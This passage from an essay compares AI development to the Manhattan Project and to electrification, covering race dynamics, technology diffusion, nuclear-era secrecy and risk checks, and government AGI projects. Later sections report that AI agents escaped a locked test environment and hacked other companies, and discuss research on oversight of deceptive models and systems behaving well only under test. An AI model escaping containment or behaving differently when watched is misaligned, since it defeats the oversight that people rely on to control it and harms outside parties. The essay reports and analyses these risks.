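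Companies do seem to reason this way. Anthropic removed a unilateral commitment from its safety policy, and Futures Garden's *The AI Race* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That may have been sensible for one company, but if every company reasons the same way, none will slow down first.

Competition between companies is enough to make a race real, with pressure to cut corners, but that doesn't mean the government should join in. Roosevelt could not order German physicists to slow down, but the American government can impose the same safety rules on every company within its borders, so that none loses ground to the others by obeying them. Opponents of such rules often cite China. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring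 safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Testing could use up part of an American lead that is only months long. How much that would matter depends on whether China would use the time to race to build AGI or to keep using AI in its factories and offices.

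## Is a weapon the wrong precedent?

Chinese plans to put AI into factories and offices resemble the spread of electricity more than the building of a bomb. A weapon has one main use and works as soon as it is built, whereas electricity had thousands of uses, and American factories took about forty years to gain much from it. If AI follows electricity's course, it matters less who builds the best model first, and societies have longer to adapt.

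Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) takes its definition from Richard Lipsey and two colleagues. Such a technology has a lot of room for improvement, many uses, a place in many products and processes, and strong complementarities with other technologies. The effects are slow because of these complementarities. An electric motor by itself saves a factory a little fuel. The large gains come when engineers redesign the machines, the building and the jobs to suit it, and each industry has to work out its own redesign.

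Calling a technology general-purpose isn't enough to predict how slow its effects will be. Lipsey's list of such technologies runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand". The usual evidence for a long delay comes from one well-studied case.

### Forty years of the electric motor

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how electricity replaced this system in three steps between 1880 and 1930. Owners first swapped the steam engine for a large electric motor and kept the shaft. Then they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally, they removed the shafts and gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called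 unit drive.

The first American central power station opened in 1881. David (1990) found in *The Dynamo & the Computer* that electric motors still supplied only about 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power in 1899. The share passed 50 per cent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

The delay was partly due to price, since electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. But David and Wright attribute most of it to the old factories, which still worked. An owner with a sound building full of shafts and belts had little reason to scrap it, and adding a motor to the old shafts brought few of the benefits.

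The gains from unit drive came in new buildings. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and managers could rearrange one department without stopping the rest. When investment boomed in the 1920s, many firms built such factories, and productivity rose sharply. The table shows the growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labour and capital used.

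| Country | Before the surge, per cent a year | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.2 (1909–19) | 5.3 (1919–29) | just under 2 (1929–37) |
| Japan | 2.2 (1908–20) | 4.3 (1920–30) | 2.2 (1930–38) |
| Britain | 0.6 (1873–1913) | 1.9 (1924–37) | |

Thirteen of the fourteen main groups of American industries sped up, which suggests a common cause. Electricity is one candidate, but employers also had a strong reason to use labour better, because mass immigration from Europe had ended and real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Ford's assembly methods were spreading too. David statistically links about half of the American acceleration to electric motors.

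Britain and Japan began electrifying their factories later than the United States but moved faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan, which borrowed all of the technology, had electrified its factories further than the United States by 1930. The United States therefore spent much of the forty years learning how to use electricity, and countries that could copy what it learned skipped that step. People who cite David for the rule that a general-purpose technology needs decades tend to leave out these faster cases.

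### Who gained from earlier inventions

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws on this kind of history to argue that a country pulls ahead in national power by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, and that inventing it first matters much less. He argues against the "leading sector" theory, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries.

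He compares three industrial revolutions. In his account, Britain led the first because mechanisation spread across many trades, helped by institutes that taught mechanics at night. In the second, Germany had the best chemists and the strongest chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely, and its productivity rose further. The third was the age of computers. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls fears in Washington in the 1980s that Japan would overtake the United States through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan dominated several of those industries, but computers spread further through American business, and the United States kept its lead.

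Ding thinks the winners shared a broad supply of people with ordinary engineering skills, not just a few brilliant ones. He supports this with a statistical comparison of a larger group of countries, relating software engineering training to computer use. He concludes that the United States is better placed than China to train enough people for AI. He also thinks American officials worry too much about advanced technology leaking to China, and that they harm their own country when they turn away Chinese students.

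Several scholars tested the argument in a 2025 exchange, Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States for a simpler reason, its much smaller population. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's income per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. These figures can't be on the same basis, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people at 85 per cent of the income would produce only about 43 per cent of the output. The 71 per cent figure probably reflects a strong yen. Kang's objection weakens the Japanese case, which matters because Japan is the clearest example of a country that led in the new industries and still did not win.

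Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen argue that Ding's theory risks being circular because he does not specify in advance which schools and training systems count as good, so it is tempting to find good ones wherever a technology spread. Ding concedes that he has not specified this, but replies that the institutions always did the same job in different forms. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology early enough for the theory to guide policy. Ding points to attempts to do so by counting how many patent fields mention a technology.

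Some readers claim more for Ding's argument than he does. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank, that he does not fully explain Britain's rise, only how technology contributed if it was the driving force. His cases all concern economic strength built up over decades, so they can't show whether a sudden military advantage from AI would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner fears. But if AI spreads the way machine tools did, a seven-month lead in the best model is a minor advantage, and China, by stressing adoption, is competing on what matters most.

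### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), apply the electricity precedent directly to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world only as fast as people and organisations can absorb it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, and Narayanan's slides on the essay give an AI code editor as an example. Diffusion is the spread of those products and the changes people make to use them well. Benchmarks mostly measure invention. A model can pass a law exam years before law firms reorganise around it. In fields where mistakes can kill people, such as medicine, Narayanan and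 Kapoor expect use to lag behind ability by decades.

They therefore do not regard AGI as a milestone. A post in their newsletter says there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent because it confuses capability with power. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they predict that people and organisations will keep control of AI, and that supervising it will make up a growing part of most jobs.

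Some of their critics object mainly to the name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the essay seems to allow for machines that can replace people in much of what they do within a few decades, and nobody would call such a world normal. AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution counts as transformative even if those effects take thirty years, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept transformative AI. They disagree with people like Aschenbrenner about how fast it will arrive and who will stay in charge.

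It is harder to say what would change their minds. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the essay surged, and the two rightly replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that one product release should not shift anyone's view. But they also wrote that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Alexander's question applies here too. If better models never count against the thesis because they are only inventions, its defenders need to name some change in how people use AI that would.

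### What the nuclear comparison still captures

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) reject the bomb as a general model for AI, but they don't propose electricity as the model instead. They list ten similarities between AI and the bomb, including catastrophic risk, military and civilian uses, and rivalry between great powers. The similarity they find most useful is the familiar one between uranium and advanced chips, which are both scarce inputs that few countries can supply.

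They think the differences matter more. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can take it back. No technical line separates a peaceful model from a dangerous one, because a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

Klyman and Piliero draw that last contrast too sharply. They say that reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France does it to make reactor fuel, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Governments use inspectors to keep civilian nuclear technology from being used for weapons because physics alone does not prevent it. Still, inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and there is no comparable measurement for a language model.

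Whether a weapon or electricity is the better precedent also depends on how AI is used. A hospital has to check a model, train its staff and settle who is liable for errors before using it for diagnosis, but a criminal can use the same model to break into the hospital's computers without doing any of this. The obstacles to diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow careful, legal users most and attackers least. Harmful uses could therefore spread quickly while most of the economic benefits are still years away.

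### If AI does the research

To make good use of electricity in factories, people had to invent unit drive and the single-storey plant, and teach each other how to build them. AI might do much of this kind of work itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

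They compare two growth rates. The number of human researchers, they say, rises by about 4 per cent a year, while AI's capacity for research grows much faster. In early 2025 the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold, which together allow about 25 times as many copies each year. The extra copies make little difference to science until they can do a researcher's job. Once they can, and their combined effort matches that of all human researchers, total research effort starts growing at AI's rate instead of the human rate.

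More effort does not bring progress in proportion. Ideas get harder to find, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to yield a century of progress. In their cautious scenario, the largest training runs stop growing, the number of chips that run AI doubles each year, and software efficiency improves 2.5-fold. Effort then rises by a factor of

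(2 × 2.5)¹⁰ ≈ 10 million,

which they think would be enough for more than three centuries of progress.

One objection is that research also needs experiments, which can take years however clever their designer is. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still well below the growth they project. But the 10,000-fold figure is a guess. If progress in some field depends strictly on experiments, extra thinking adds almost nothing beyond a certain point. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could choose better experiments, get more out of old data, and replace some experiments with simulations.

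They also point out that overall progress is an average, so fast fields can make up for slow ones. Even with no progress in medicine, they say, a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This weakens their conclusion more than it supports it, because a decade with a century of progress in mathematics and no new medicines would be extraordinary but would not feel like the twentieth century compressed into ten years.

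MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate that compression by imagining the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed. Physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. But most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories, and faster research alone would not have built them. They therefore add a later stage, an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that make more robots. They expect it to start gradually, because people would have to build the first ones.

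Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this about invention and still expect slow diffusion. A factory owner in 1905 was held back more by having little reason to tear down a building that worked than by a lack of ideas. But some of the old delays came from the time it took to learn, which is why Britain and Japan moved faster. AI could shorten those delays by working out how to reorganise each business and writing the software to do it. Wei and Solingen asked Ding whether AI might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers at an accelerating rate. Ding did not address this in his reply, though it is probably the most serious question for his theory, because a technology that supplies its own skilled labour would make a country's stock of engineers much less important.

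### The evidence of 2026

The precedents lead to different expectations, which we can compare with events.

| | AI like the bomb | AI like electricity | AI that automates research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A few years from a large commitment to a working system | Decades from the invention to the main economic gains | Slow until AI matches researchers, then very fast |
| Visibility | Secret until someone uses it | Public, in sales and new ways of working | Visible first inside the leading laboratories |
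| Impact | Sudden, and greatest for whoever is first | Gradual, and greatest for whoever adopts it best | Uneven, and fastest where research needs no experiments |

People have adopted AI far faster than they adopted electricity. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, about twenty years after Edison patented his lamp. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months, and more than a billion people now use AI. The comparison is skewed in AI's favour, because somebody had to wire each house for electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached people who already had a computer and an internet connection. Using a chatbot to write letters is also more like attaching an electric motor to a factory's existing drive shaft than building a new factory designed for electricity.

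The productivity figures fit that reading. The economist Alex Imas, who tracks the research in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found that the gains found in studies of individual tasks were not showing up in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the American data, he wrote that they had begun to appear there. He saw signs of a gain, but not a surge like that of the 1920s, when output per hour in American manufacturing grew by about 5 per cent a year.

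The lack of a clear economic surge so far counts only against people who expected today's models to transform the economy at once. The electricity view predicts very little effect this early, because ChatGPT is four years old, as the first power station was in 1885. The other two views also predict very little effect until someone builds the decisive system.

Mathematics is a more telling example. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse named it among the fields where AI would speed up research most, because it needs no laboratory. Four months later, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No earlier general-purpose technology could do this kind of work, so the electricity precedent leaves out something important about AI. But these results did not change how anyone runs a factory, and Narayanan and Kapoor would count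 them as invention, not diffusion.

AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far for the third column of the table. It comes from software, where results are quick to test and the developers are the first customers, so the usual obstacles to diffusion hardly apply. Anyone can observe the adoption of AI products, but the public depends on what insiders choose to reveal about the speed of AI research, nearly as much as it depended on insiders in 1944.

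The electricity view would look doubtful if the same acceleration appeared in work that depends on buildings, patients and regulators. One sign would be if, before 2030 and less than a decade after ChatGPT, American productivity grew about as fast as it did in the 1920s. If AI research keeps speeding up and no such surge comes, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the economy, even if they are wrong about what AI can do.

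## What could the scientists do about the dangers they foresaw?

If the public learns about AI research mainly from insiders, it matters a lot what those insiders do with their knowledge. Several of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb foresaw its dangers years before it existed. They tried to keep discoveries from Germany, checked whether a bomb could accidentally destroy the world, and finally tried to influence how their own government used it.

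### The campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilárd proposed limits on publication in 1935, more than three years before anyone discovered fission. He suggested that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unimpressed, according to Weart. They thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected him of taking out patents to make money.

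After the discovery of fission, Szilárd tried again with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Szilárd later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord has noticed the same misunderstanding in discussions of AI, where researchers use "conservative" to mean expecting slow progress and safety experts use it to mean expecting fast progress.

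In March 1939 the Columbia physicists sent a journal their papers on the neutrons released in fission. A few days later Szilárd and Edward Teller argued for holding them back. Fermi believed that scientists had a duty to publish, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. Ord approves of following the majority in such cases, because if each scientist decides alone, the one who worries least will publish, and the secret will be out even if all the others objected.

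Szilárd's friends then tried to extend the arrangement to other countries. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

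Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. In February Szilárd had warned Joliot-Curie that a cable about secrecy might follow, but none came for weeks, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and they published their first results. When the cable arrived, they doubted that everyone would honour a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also wanted credit for their work, partly to raise money for nuclear power. And they thought the secret was already out, because an American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten them to the discovery. Szilárd explained the error, but Joliot-Curie cabled back, "my opinion is to publish now."

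The team's paper of 22 April estimated three or four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. MIRI, summarising Katja Grace's case study of Szilárd, concludes that the paper led several powers to start nuclear programmes. Weart thinks the secrecy plan nearly succeeded. Even if it had, it would probably have gained only months, since several physicists had already thought of a chain reaction.

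In 1940 Szilárd did better, because he had to persuade only a few people in America. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant graphite might work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd asked him not to publish, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually took Szilárd's side. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilárd a paper explaining how to make the element now called plutonium. Szilárd replied that his own latest paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner agreed to wait.

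That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send all papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The government took no part. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. As the German army was overrunning France, Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

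### Did the secrets matter?

The strongest evidence that the secrecy mattered has been Germany's rejection of graphite, which might not have happened if Fermi's result had been published. The usual explanation for the rejection is a faulty measurement that Walther Bothe made in January 1941.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) argues that Bothe's error made little difference. Park, Herzele and Koeth translated the German reports and recalculated the results with modern data. Physicists measure a material's tendency to absorb neutrons in millibarns, and a German theorist had calculated that a reactor could not work if carbon's figure was above 7.8. The table compares the figure Bothe found with the one he should have found.

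| Material | Bothe's figure, 1941 | Modern figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best German industrial graphite | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 | about 3.2 |

Bothe was badly wrong about pure carbon, but much less wrong about the graphite that German factories could supply, because it contained a few parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months. The German army knew about it when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but rejected graphite anyway because it believed nobody could make it purer in practice. Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the raw material for the cleanest graphite, since January 1940, and its steel industry was desperately short of coke. The Americans also had trouble getting pure graphite until they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

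Werner Heisenberg predicted in 1939 that the figure for pure carbon would be 3 millibarns, and Fermi's secret measurement was also 3. If Fermi had published, the Germans would have had good reason to trust Heisenberg's prediction and suspect that Bothe's sample was impure. They might then have looked for purer carbon a year earlier, when the war was going better for them. We don't know whether they would have noticed the paper, since they overlooked the Soviet measurement in the same journal, or whether they would have found enough pure carbon.

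Withholding Turner's paper probably achieved less. The Germans thought of a plutonium bomb about two months after he wrote the paper, and the Soviets had missed the published paper on neptunium, so they might well have missed Turner's too.

Grace concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. This may have made little difference in the end, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. She also doubts that his other efforts achieved much. His secret patent didn't keep the idea of a chain reaction from others or interest the military in it, and the committee that Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. Still, the secrecy had little downside, so it was worth trying.

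### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss using an atomic bomb to ignite a hydrogen bomb. Teller asked whether the heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy from that fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton.

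Hans Bethe, who was at the meeting, soon calculated that such a fire was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later studied the problem more thoroughly at Los Alamos. The fire could spread only if fusion added energy to the hot air faster than the air lost it as radiation. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report by Konopinski, Teller and a colleague, who found that the losses were larger at every temperature. This held even though they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. At the temperature where the margin was smallest, losses were still about 1.6 times the gains, and only bombs far larger than those planned could have made the air that hot. The three scientists also identified another energy loss that would make a chain reaction in air impossible. Their report came out a year after the Trinity test, so the earlier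 calculations may have differed in detail.

Many accounts add that Compton set a numerical limit on the acceptable risk. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton would go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives slightly less than one in three million, and presents it as the calculated risk, not a limit. Other writers give three in 100,000, about 90 times Scientific American's figure.

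These numbers may never have been based on a calculation. Bethe said Compton had not seen his work or Konopinski's. Their method also compared two amounts of energy, which does not produce a probability. If the physics was right, the chance of igniting the air was zero, so the risk was that the physicists had made a mistake.

The blog essay *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* admires the care taken in this episode. Some of the best physicists of their generation took a far-fetched danger seriously in the middle of a war, did the calculations and went over them together. Bethe was completely certain of the answer by the time of the test.

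Ord gives the physicists credit for checking, but not for how they did it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and they were judging a weapon they wanted their country to have. He suggests one team could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead while another worked on the problem independently. He also doubts that a handful of scientists from one country had the right to decide for everyone that the check was good enough.

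Ord cites Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, as evidence that such experts can be wrong. Los Alamos predicted 5 megatons, but the bomb released about 15. The scientists had assumed that lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing. Instead, it supplied more energy than the lithium-6 they were counting on. The explosion contaminated a much larger area than planned.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the wartime physicists. The Bravo team was trying to predict the most likely yield, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues were looking for an upper limit and exaggerated the danger on purpose. But exaggerating the danger of a known reaction does not protect against overlooking another one, as the Bravo team did. Outside reviewers would have had a better chance of spotting such an omission than colleagues who shared the same assumptions.

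### A Compton constant for AI

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they build superintelligence. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper that Tegmark co-wrote, define the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of such a system. They point out that if a developer takes this risk repeatedly, the chance of staying in control after a time t is

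(1 − p)^(t/τ),

where p is the Compton constant and τ is the time between one risk and the next. With a 10 per cent risk once a year, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after about six and a half years. With a risk of three in a million, it would take some 230,000 years.

The formula's result is only as reliable as the value of p, which nobody knows how to calculate. Engels and colleagues tested how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four simple games. They estimated that when the stronger model was 400 points ahead on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, supervision would succeed 52 per cent of the time in one game and 9 per cent in another. They acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real supervision, and that they told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be.

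Such experiments could show which methods of supervision work better, but researchers can't yet use them to calculate a Compton constant. Konopinski and his colleagues could set an upper limit because they knew which quantities mattered and roughly how large each could be. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave. An AI system might also behave well only during tests, a problem that physicists studying nitrogen didn't have.

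So people state their beliefs instead. Engels and colleagues report that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent or more. Some of these people mean human extinction and others mean a loss of control, so even matching estimates may refer to different outcomes.

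If a company published a Compton constant today, it would mostly be an opinion, and a precise figure could make it look like more than that. Ord's suggestions for the 1940s would be more useful. A company can ask an independent team to look for reasons not to train or release a system, and it doesn't have to agree on a probability first. METR's inspections of Anthropic are a step in that direction.

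### The protests against using the bomb

By the time Germany was close to defeat, some of the scientists were worried about what their own side would do with the bomb, but they had little say. In 1941 Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small group of senior officials, and Vannevar Bush had told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because the scientists had thought harder about the consequences than the politicians had.

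Joseph Rotblat's resignation in late 1944 had little effect. The project went on without him, and since he had to keep his reasons secret, his example could not influence many others.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck and including Szilárd, wrote the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in an uninhabited place. The government had asked Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton whether a harmless demonstration could make Japan surrender, and they reluctantly concluded that it could not.

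Szilárd also went to see James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Byrnes told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. On 17 July, the day after the Trinity test, Szilárd and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him to consider the danger of an arms race, and not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the full terms of surrender and refused them. Ord writes that the petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman. Groves then fired many of the signers.

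None of these protests changed how the government used the bomb, and they probably came too late to do so. Between 1942 and 1944 the Army badly needed the scientists and could not have replaced many of them. They could have demanded a say in policy then, but most of them thought they were racing Hitler and did not want to slow the work. By July 1945 the bomb worked and the factories were producing material for more. The scientists had more success in public after the war, when some of them founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Ord credits them with foresight and some notable successes, "but not obviously creating good effects overall".

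### Do AI company staff have more influence?

AI researchers have begun to protest in larger numbers. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

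Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma because each might prefer that everyone slow down but would lose ground by slowing down alone.

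Private employment gives today's staff at AI companies some advantages over the scientists of 1945. They can resign and say why, whereas Rotblat could not tell even his colleagues why he left. A rival will also probably hire them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, published his reasons for resigning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the resulting argument made millions of people aware that AI researchers routinely estimate the risk of human extinction.

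Competition also limits what staff at one company can achieve. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google reportedly began negotiating for the work. Nearly a thousand employees of those two companies signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to refuse the same uses. If the staff of only one company had objected, the work could have gone to the other.

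"Pacing the Frontier" avoided this problem because people at all the main companies signed it. It also had their managers' support, which the 1945 petition lacked. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI backing the idea. This support made the letter harder for the government to ignore, but it also means we can learn little from the letter about whether employees can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. Like Szilárd, the signatories still depended on the government to act.

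AI staff probably have more influence than the atomic scientists did in 1945, mainly because the companies still need them. That influence may not last. In June Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. If AI takes over most of the research as well, a threat to resign will count for much less. Staff who want to set conditions should do so while they are still hard to replace. A government project could also weaken their position by leaving them with a single employer and secrecy rules like those that silenced Rotblat.

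## Does the record support a government project to build AGI?

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies could work for the Pentagon under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, instead of being nationalised. He describes his main claim as a prediction, but also calls the project the only sane option.

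Aschenbrenner bases the prediction partly on how governments behaved in earlier emergencies. American officials neglected the bomb for two years and then committed to it almost overnight. In early 2020 they played down Covid, and within weeks Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of GDP. He expects a similar reversal once most experts agree that AGI is close and something frightening happens, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure or the discovery of Chinese spies in an American laboratory.

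### From a forecast to the Genesis Mission

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its key recommendations. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders. The recommendation does not specify a budget, a deadline or who would run the programme. It defines AGI as systems that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. Two years later, the United States had no such programme.

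The Energy Department adopted the comparison in 2025 but meant something much looser. The department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) records Chris Wright's "new Manhattan Project" speech, which opened an event where more than 1,000 government scientists spent a day trying out AI models. Wright's immediate demand was for more energy. In July he wrote that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. In response to a similar post from his department, the Common Dreams opinion piece *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* called the original project a warning and not a blueprint.

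On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" but did not mention AGI. It directed the Energy Department to build a computing platform for science, train models on the government's huge collections of scientific data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as nuclear fusion and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order provided no money, so the mission depended on what Congress appropriated.

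The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) announced the first $320 million for the Genesis Mission in December 2025. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. According to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026), about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to their models and other help.

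But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $468 million. Amazon plans to invest more than that every day in 2026. At its peak share of GDP, the Manhattan Project would cost about $126 billion a year today. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding" and would take a decade. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Gil has also had to answer reports that his office was diverting money from other research, and that the mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years.

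Genesis is therefore a programme for using AI in science, and it relies partly on private companies' models. It is a poor test of whether a state project could produce AGI, because that is not its goal. Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed yet, since he allowed until 2028, but by December 2026 the companies had not merged and Congress had not appropriated anything close to trillions of dollars.

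### The best case from history

The Manhattan Project was very fast. The historian Alex Wellerstein, a sharp critic of attempts to copy it, calls the progress from table-top experiments in 1939 to a working weapons industry in 1945 "near-miraculous". But AI companies already spend more than the wartime project did, so advocates of a government project need reasons other than the money it could spend.

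One argument for a government project is that it can pay for several approaches at once, as Groves did. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, oppose a new Manhattan Project but accept this argument. They think private money is too concentrated on generative AI, and that China could surprise the United States if another technical approach worked better. The wartime project's history supports this view, since its backup methods saved it when the plutonium gun failed. But a government can fund other approaches through grants without taking over the companies that work on generative AI.
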